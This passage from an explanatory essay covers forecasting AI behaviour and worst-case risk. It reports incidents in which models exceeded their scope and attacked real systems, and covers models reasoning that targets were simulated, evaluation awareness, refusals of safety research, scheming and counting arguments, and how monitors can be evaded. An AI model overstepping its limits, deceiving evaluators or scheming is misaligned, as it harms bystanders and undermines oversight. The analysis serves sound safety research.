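The instructions in those incidents described a simulation, and Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. In July, Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. If that were right, the failure would have been easy to predict and prevent, since a model that is careful whenever it knows people could get hurt needs only accurate information.

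Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September. The company had shown the outputs of the model's tools one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet. Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing malicious software, adding evidence that the surroundings were real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

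A blunter one-line statement that the host was live on the public internet made the model abandon its original route in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since.

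The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model, Mythos 5, ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into the software project of someone unconnected with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

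The institute then replayed this case with simulated tools. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary from which the model continued its task. They added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

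With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it kept attacking at the same rate. With all 16 clarifications, it attacked in all 25 replays. When the summary also contained a section explicitly forbidding the attack, it attacked in three of 25.

These replays appear to conflict with Anthropic's, in which the model abandoned its original plan when told plainly that the host was real. One likely reason is that Anthropic put its statement in the latest output the model had read, while the institute put its clarifications in a long summary of earlier work. The fading effect of the scope reminder supports this explanation, but the two incidents also differed in other ways, and nobody has tested it directly. If the placement of a statement does matter this much, a model's behaviour is harder to forecast.

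Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Only three showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. Asking a model what it would be wrong to do therefore does not measure what it will do in the middle of a long task. A good score on such questions supports a forecast only if we assume that judgement and action go together, and in this comparison they often did not.

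Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation in 12% of its answers, though the year was correct. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded whatever conclusions let a model finish its task. Anthropic, which can inspect the training, found such reasoning there, but it didn't become more common as training went on, and the company couldn't identify a single cause. Without knowing the cause, it is hard to predict which other situations would bring out the same behaviour.

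Defenders of forecasting can point out that the failures followed a pattern. Mythos 5 kept pursuing its assigned task, and researchers at two organizations reproduced the behaviour. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as severe as its four. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach an outside system, so the relevant failure rate is the rate among those that did.

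The gap in testing was also ordinary. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within its scope. Each of these features is easy to imagine, and the company's tests now include the combination. But the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features, and twenty features that can each be present or absent give more than a million.

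### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

Newer models did much better. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how often each one attempted the last stage of an attack on an outsider. When a model stopped short of that stage, they classified the reasons in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs that reached the last stage | Main stated reason for stopping earlier |
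|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows show how little we can learn from a score alone. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a perfect record, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because an attack looked too difficult. If its stated reasons are accurate, we should expect it to do worse than Opus 5.5 where attacking is easier.

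The results for Opus 5.5 are uncertain for a different reason. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of its runs. The newer Anthropic models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether these models have become better behaved or better at recognizing this kind of test. GPT-6 Astra, on the other hand, may have attacked more often than it would have if it had believed its tool results were real, because it stated in 89% of runs that they were fabricated.

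UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model passes 300 independent tests. This would normally put its failure rate in such situations below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But if the model suspected it was being tested in 96% of them, only 12 runs show how it behaves without that suspicion. Passing all 12 is consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%, at the same confidence level. Even this assumes that the model had no suspicions when it mentioned none.

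The calculation matters only if suspicion changes what the model does and is less common in real use than in tests. A model that always suspected a test would behave the same way in real use, so its test results would carry over. The 96% therefore needs to be compared with a figure from real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a related figure from OpenAI, which found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use. That figure concerns a different model and a different suspicion, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. But it does show that models sometimes mistake real work for a simulation, so testers shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model wrote that nothing was real.

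Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. The researchers confirmed no cases of sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to take part in some of the research. Open refusal is much less worrying than sabotage because the people in charge can see it. The study is good evidence that these models don't routinely sabotage safety research, but how well it predicts their behaviour in a real company depends on how closely the simulation resembles one.

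### A developer's forecast and its reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a forecast of this kind, arguing that catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by the company's models is unlikely. It rates the risk "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company bases its forecast on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Among other limitations, it notes that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

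Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed its argument and did not retest the models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

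Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

How much a reassuring assessment should raise our confidence that the risk is low depends on how often its methods catch a problem that is really there. Suppose we think the odds are 9 to 1 that the risk is low, and an assessment then finds nothing alarming. If it had a 95% chance of finding nothing when the risk is low and a 10% chance when the risk is high, the odds improve to about 86 to 1. If the chance is 80% when the risk is high, they improve only to about 11 to 1. One way to measure how often the methods catch problems is to plant some and see whether the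 assessors notice, although planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones.

The institute's exercises show that earlier models can be a poor guide to how a new model will behave. The share of runs that reached the last stage of an attack rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, though Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue, so its real rate may be higher. For OpenAI's models, the share rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Assuming that a new model would behave like its predecessor worked fairly well in OpenAI's study of ordinary conversations. In the institute's exercises, it would have badly underestimated the attack rates of two of these three successors and overestimated those of the newer Anthropic models, which had lower rates than Mythos 5.

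An argument from limited capabilities holds up better across new situations. A model that can't carry out a complicated plan can't do so in an untested situation either, so the forecast needs no assumption about the model's dispositions. It does need tests that bring out the model's full ability, and it stops working once a model becomes capable enough. Jurkovic and colleagues' agreement therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and gives little reason to expect the same of more capable successors.

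## Deciding when to plan for the worst case

After working through the four checks, a hospital or company still has to decide whether to use the model. Every model has a bad worst case, so refusing models for that reason would rule out all of them. But the hospital or company can't always ignore the worst case, because sometimes someone is trying to cause it.

### Reasons to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that people assume the worst for several different reasons and often confuse them. His most important distinction is between facing an opponent and drawing from a set of possibilities that includes many bad ones.

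Even a rare bad case matters when an opponent can choose the input. Suppose a million messages could reach an agent that handles a company's email, and 100 of them would make it send confidential files to a stranger. If messages arrive at random, each one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a leak. An attacker who can find one of the 100 will send it. If the developers fix half of these weaknesses, they halve the risk from random messages, but an attacker who can find one of the remaining 50 can still cause a leak.

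Without an opponent, it matters how common the bad cases are. Shlegeris applies this to training, which isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model. If some dangerous models could pass every test, developers need to know how likely training is to produce one. But once a model with harmful goals is running, it may act as an opponent by looking for actions that its overseers would miss.

A developer may therefore need both kinds of reasoning for the same system. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has harmful goals, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions picked at random. A capable model with harmful goals could pick its actions from the 1% that the monitor misses, so the risk might still be close to 1%, rather than the 0.01% it would be if the model picked harmful actions at random.

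The impossibility theorems prove only that bad cases exist. For example, the theorem of Ruan and colleagues in the first check allows for a hospital where nearly every slide is a copy of one healthy patch that the classifier calls a tumour. No ordinary hospital is like that, so the theorem is a poor reason to reject the classifier. An insurer that paid for treatment whenever the classifier found a tumour would have much more reason to worry, because a fraudulent clinic could submit that patch thousands of times. A target distribution that exploits the model's weaknesses is realistic when someone can study the model and profit from its mistakes.

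Some cases fall in between, as commenters on Shlegeris's essay pointed out. Most software users don't want to break the software, but pursuing their goals leads them to unusual cases more often than chance would. Repetition also makes rare events likely. If each training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent runs does so is 63%.

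People can also plan for bad cases without expecting them. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that is secure under this assumption also works when nobody is eavesdropping. Others plan for the scenarios in which their work would make the most difference. If the chance of success follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as work accumulates, a little extra work raises that chance about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks failure is unlikely might therefore work on scenarios that are worse than they expect. Removing many small risks can also be worthwhile, since a plan with 50 independent ways to fail, each with a probability of 1%, fails about 40% of the time.

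These reasons call for different replies to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. The cryptographer can agree and still plan for it. Someone worried about an attacker can answer that attackers look for far-fetched cases, so the objector would have to show that no such case exists or that nobody could find it. But someone who claims that bad cases are common has to defend that claim.

### Which worst-case goals are achievable

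Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, wrote in a comment on the essay that worst-case assumptions usually make machine learning problems impossible, because of the no-free-lunch theorem. He thought it reasonable to assume the worst about one part of a problem. He had once tried making as few statistical assumptions as possible and assuming the worst about everything else, but those few assumptions were unrealistic and the method was too brittle. He was more hopeful that assumptions based on experiments would still hold for much more advanced systems.

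David Dalrymple, another researcher, drew almost the opposite lesson from the same theorems. In a comment quoted by AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, he argued that worst-case problems are too easy. In the ten-input example, every learner's worst case is to get all four unseen inputs wrong, so no learner does better in the worst case than one that always answers "no". He concluded that researchers have to evaluate average cases to make progress, and that this is harder.

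The two were using different standards. Steinhardt replied that the solution with the best worst case is usually unacceptably bad, and that people need an acceptable one. Dalrymple agreed that meeting a fixed standard in the worst case is typically impossible in machine learning. He also suggested a standard between the worst case and the average: doing well on all but a small share of cases. Engineers already measure website delays this way, and Dwork, Hu and Shao's guarantee is similar in that it covers all but a small fraction of new hospitals.

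Another commenter replied to Steinhardt that good predictions are impossible in the worst case, but low regret is a sensible goal. Regret, as in the second check, compares a learner with its rivals. Suppose a hospital has ten classifiers and learns the correct diagnosis after each case. An algorithm called Hedge gives each classifier a weight, lowers the weights of those that were wrong, and picks a classifier for the next case with probability proportional to its weight. For T cases and d classifiers, *Best-case lower bounds in online learning* (2021) gives a worst-case regret of order √(T log d). If the hospital tunes the algorithm to a known number of cases, the bound is

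√(T ln d / 2)

Over 10,000 cases, Hedge should therefore make at most about 107 more mistakes on average than the best of the ten classifiers. This holds even if an opponent chooses the cases, as long as the opponent can't foresee Hedge's random picks.

Low regret may not help much after a distribution shift, as the second check showed. Suppose classifier A is always right for the first 5,000 cases and always wrong for the next 5,000, while classifier B does the opposite. Either one alone makes 5,000 mistakes. *Best-case lower bounds in online learning* proves that Hedge can never do much better than the best single classifier, so it makes roughly 5,000 mistakes too, although switching from A to B halfway would have avoided all of them. Hedge also has to make mistakes to learn, so it suits settings where people find out about each mistake and can tolerate it.

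The same commenter hoped that another sensible worst-case goal would be a robot that never deliberately kills its owner, though it isn't clear that anyone can achieve this. The goal is much less demanding than correct predictions everywhere, because an unsure robot can refuse to act, much as a classifier can decline a case. It seems best to assume the worst about the parts of a problem that an opponent controls. The company with the email agent could assume that strangers will send the agent the most harmful messages they can write, but use past records to estimate how often its servers will fail.

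### The counting argument for misaligned AI

Of the claims about how common bad cases are, the most disputed is about the goals of future AI systems. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, makes the basic argument that many different motivations could lead an AI to do well in training. An AI trained to paint a barn red might end up with a preference for bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks. Each would produce a red barn in training, but they could lead to very different behaviour if the AI became much more intelligent.

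The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined a counting argument about *scheming*, which means behaving well in training to gain power later. A model with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to scheme, while a model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. In that sense, there are more schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well in training. He prefers the cautious conclusion that scheming deserves substantial weight unless we have a reason to think training avoids it.

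In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope (2024) reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. A function picked at random from these would get only about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million unseen problems right, yet networks trained on this task do generalize.

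In one experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail elsewhere. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but less than 53% accurate on test data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that was 98.5% accurate on test data. Many of the bad networks had parameters similar to the good one's, but ordinary training tends not to find them.

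According to *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), counting arguments wrongly assume that every possibility is equally likely. The paper illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The question has no answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord. Similarly, a count of possible goals gives no probability until someone specifies how training selects among them.

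People also use counting arguments to conclude that AI can't work. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, segyges discusses a 2024 paper by van Rooij and colleagues that claims to prove that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. One of its premises is that even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. segyges objects that the problems people want to solve have structure. The same objection applies to the uniform average in the second check.

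Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied to Belrose and Pope that they should have counted parameter settings instead of functions, because training sets a network's parameters and many settings can produce the same function. Simple rules get far more weight in this kind of count. For example, among programs of exactly 100 bits, a rule that needs only 20 bits leaves 80 bits free, so 2^80 programs implement it, while only 2^40 implement a rule that needs 60 bits. With this weighting, the count no longer predicts that networks will fail to generalize. Hubinger thinks it still supports the worry about scheming, but critics pointed out that nobody knows enough about how parameters map to behaviour to carry out the count for a real network.

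A more important reply is that a bias can favour generalization without favouring the kind we want. When the task is adding numbers, the simple rule is also the correct one, but in the tumour example the simpler rule may be to go by stain colour. Belrose and Pope have good evidence that training favours regular patterns over arbitrary ones, but they would need further evidence that the patterns it favours are the ones developers intended.

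An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which a commenter on the essay cites, supports part of each side's case. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to go right instead of going to the coin, so it generalized in an unintended way. But putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. The agent then learned the intended rule, even though a vast number of strange rules also fit those episodes.

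This remedy might not work on a schemer. An agent that only goes right loses reward when the coin moves, whereas a schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, because good behaviour in training serves its other goal. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, makes this argument and adds that counting is negligible evidence about systems that can't scheme. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that developers also change which motivations survive by testing models after training and rejecting some of them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that this approach leaves out how a model's own reflection might change its motivations.

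Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope with an analogy. Suppose Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know only that he ate out on Saturday. It seems quite likely that he ate at a Chinese restaurant. We then learn that he went golfing the week before, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Bob evidently doesn't always choose the more common option, but we still know little about his taste in food. Carlsmith accepts that real evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh any count. In *Summing up "Scheming AIs"*, he finds some comfort in selection pressures that the counting argument leaves out.

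*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a similar middle position, which seems the most reasonable one. Counting gives some reason not to dismiss a possibility, but that reason is weaker when the count is further from how developers actually train models. In a discussion of the essay, its author points out that most DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would presumably not give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of the counting argument doesn't support a figure that low, because refuting an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false. They also argue, but only briefly, that training has biases against scheming.

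### What 10,000 tests without a failure can show

Suppose a company has run an agent through 10,000 independent tests without a failure and expects a million uses. If the failure rate in tests is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.03%

so the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, in line with the 3/n rule used earlier. (*CPUNeSy* (2026) uses the same formula for 233 cases without an error, which gives a limit of about 1.3%.) To get the expected number of failures, the company multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does. The answer depends on how use differs from testing:

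| Assumption about use | Limit on expected failures per million uses | Limit after 100,000 tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Use has the same distribution as testing | 300 | 30 |
| No situation is more than 10 times as common in use as in testing | 3,000 | 300 |
| 1% of uses are unlike anything tested, and the rest resemble testing | 10,300 | 10,030 |
| None | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the second row, each situation contributes at most ten times as many failures as it would if actual use matched testing, so the limit is ten times as high. In the third row, the tests provide no information about 10,000 of the uses, so all of those might fail. The other 990,000 uses add about 300 failures to the limit. Running ten times as many tests would barely lower this limit, but reducing the untested share from 1% to 0.1% would lower it to about 1,300.

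The first three rows also assume that the agent behaves the same way in a given situation whether or not it is being tested, which evaluation awareness would undermine. And they assume that the tests are independent. If the 10,000 tests were 100 scenarios with 100 rewordings each, and the wording made no difference, the company would have only 100 independent tests, and the first limit would be about 30,000.

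Drug researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If the company's checks detect only half of all failures, the first limit doubles to 600. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the calculation also works for subgroups. If only 200 of the tests involved payments, the limit on the failure rate for payments is about 1.5%, fifty times the overall figure.

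The company also has to justify the numbers in its assumptions. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), a paper on power grids, discusses a controller whose own decisions change the conditions it operates in. Nobody then knows the ratio of a situation's frequency in use to its frequency in past data. An agent changes its surroundings too, so a limit of ten on this ratio would be hard to defend before anyone has watched the agent work.

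A short trial in real use could help estimate the untested share. If 100 of 10,000 randomly chosen real tasks are the only ones of their kind, a classic estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts the chance that the next task is of a new kind at about 1%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a related method for the probability of meeting a failure that testing hasn't yet revealed. Testers can update an upper limit on this probability as results arrive and stop once it is low enough. The limit has to depend on the data. Without assumptions, any limit fixed in advance would have to be 100%, because there could always be so many rare kinds of failure that testing finds almost none of them. The method can also allow for differences between testing and use, but only if the company knows what they are.

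It helps to keep the measured and assumed parts of such a figure separate. *READY or Not* (2026) does this for systems in which an agent handles some cases and passes the rest to human reviewers. It computes a confidence limit for the agent's measured success rate but not for the reviewers' assumed rate. Similarly, in the third row of the table, the tests support the 300 failures among familiar uses, while the other 10,000 come from assuming the worst.

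Shlegeris's distinction helps the company decide whether to keep that assumption. If unfamiliar situations arise by accident, and the agent has failed in about 5% of comparable situations, a more realistic estimate for the untested part is 500 failures, which brings the total to about 800. If attackers create the unfamiliar situations, the company should keep the estimate of 10,000. It should also doubt the 1% figure, since attackers who find a weakness will use it more often.

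### How much risk is acceptable

The company may not need to settle which assumption is right. Suppose the agent saves $1 per use, or $1 million in total. If each failure costs $10, even 10,300 failures would cost $103,000, so the agent is worth using under any of the first three assumptions. If each failure costs $1,000, 300 failures would cost $300,000, but 3,000 would cost $3 million. The decision then depends on how closely use resembles testing, so the company has a reason to pay for better evidence.

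It also has to decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* found that 6.10% of one model's answers to its test prompts were gibberish, while another model produced almost none. Counting gibberish as a failure would add about 61,000 failures per million such prompts for the first model and hardly any for the second. A company choosing a customer service agent might care a great deal about this difference, while one worried only about dangerous instructions might care very little.

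An average cost is a poor guide when a failure could be catastrophic or permanent. If the agent drafts emails that someone reads before sending, the company can correct the agent's mistakes and learn from them. If the agent can delete the only copy of patients' records, one failure may be too many, and none of the limits in the table is low enough. The company can then restrict what the agent can do. For example, a spending limit of $50 per task, if it works, keeps losses from payments to $50 per task, whatever tasks the agent is given. Releasing the agent for only 1,000 uses at first also limits how many failures can happen before someone reviews the results.

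Monitoring can replace some assumptions with evidence, but the method has to suit the kind of shift. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested methods for detecting changes in the inputs to a language-model classifier. When only the proportions of the labels changed, every detector based on the model's confidence or internal representations missed the shift. A simple statistical test on how often the model gave each answer detected it in 95% to 99% of cases. A hospital that began receiving far more tumour cases could therefore miss the change if it monitored only the classifier's confidence.

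The power-grid paper recommends checking a fresh sample of current cases instead of modeling the shift. If the company thoroughly checks 3,000 randomly chosen real uses and finds no failures, it can put the failure rate during that period below about 0.1%, or 1,000 per million. This is much lower than the 10,300 in the table because the sample includes the kinds of situation that were missing from the tests. The new bound may not help later if conditions change again.

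Random checks also can't rule out a very rare failure. If the agent takes one disastrous action in a million uses, a sample of 3,000 has only a 0.3% chance of including it, and finding it afterwards wouldn't undo the harm. The company would need to check every potentially disastrous action before it took effect. In a few of the incidents with AI agents described earlier, models attacked real outside systems while pursuing an assigned task, so designing those checks only for accidents would be unwise. If the agent might look for ways around the checks, the company should test them with people or models that are trying to get past them, because checks that catch most ordinary mistakes could still miss deliberate evasion.
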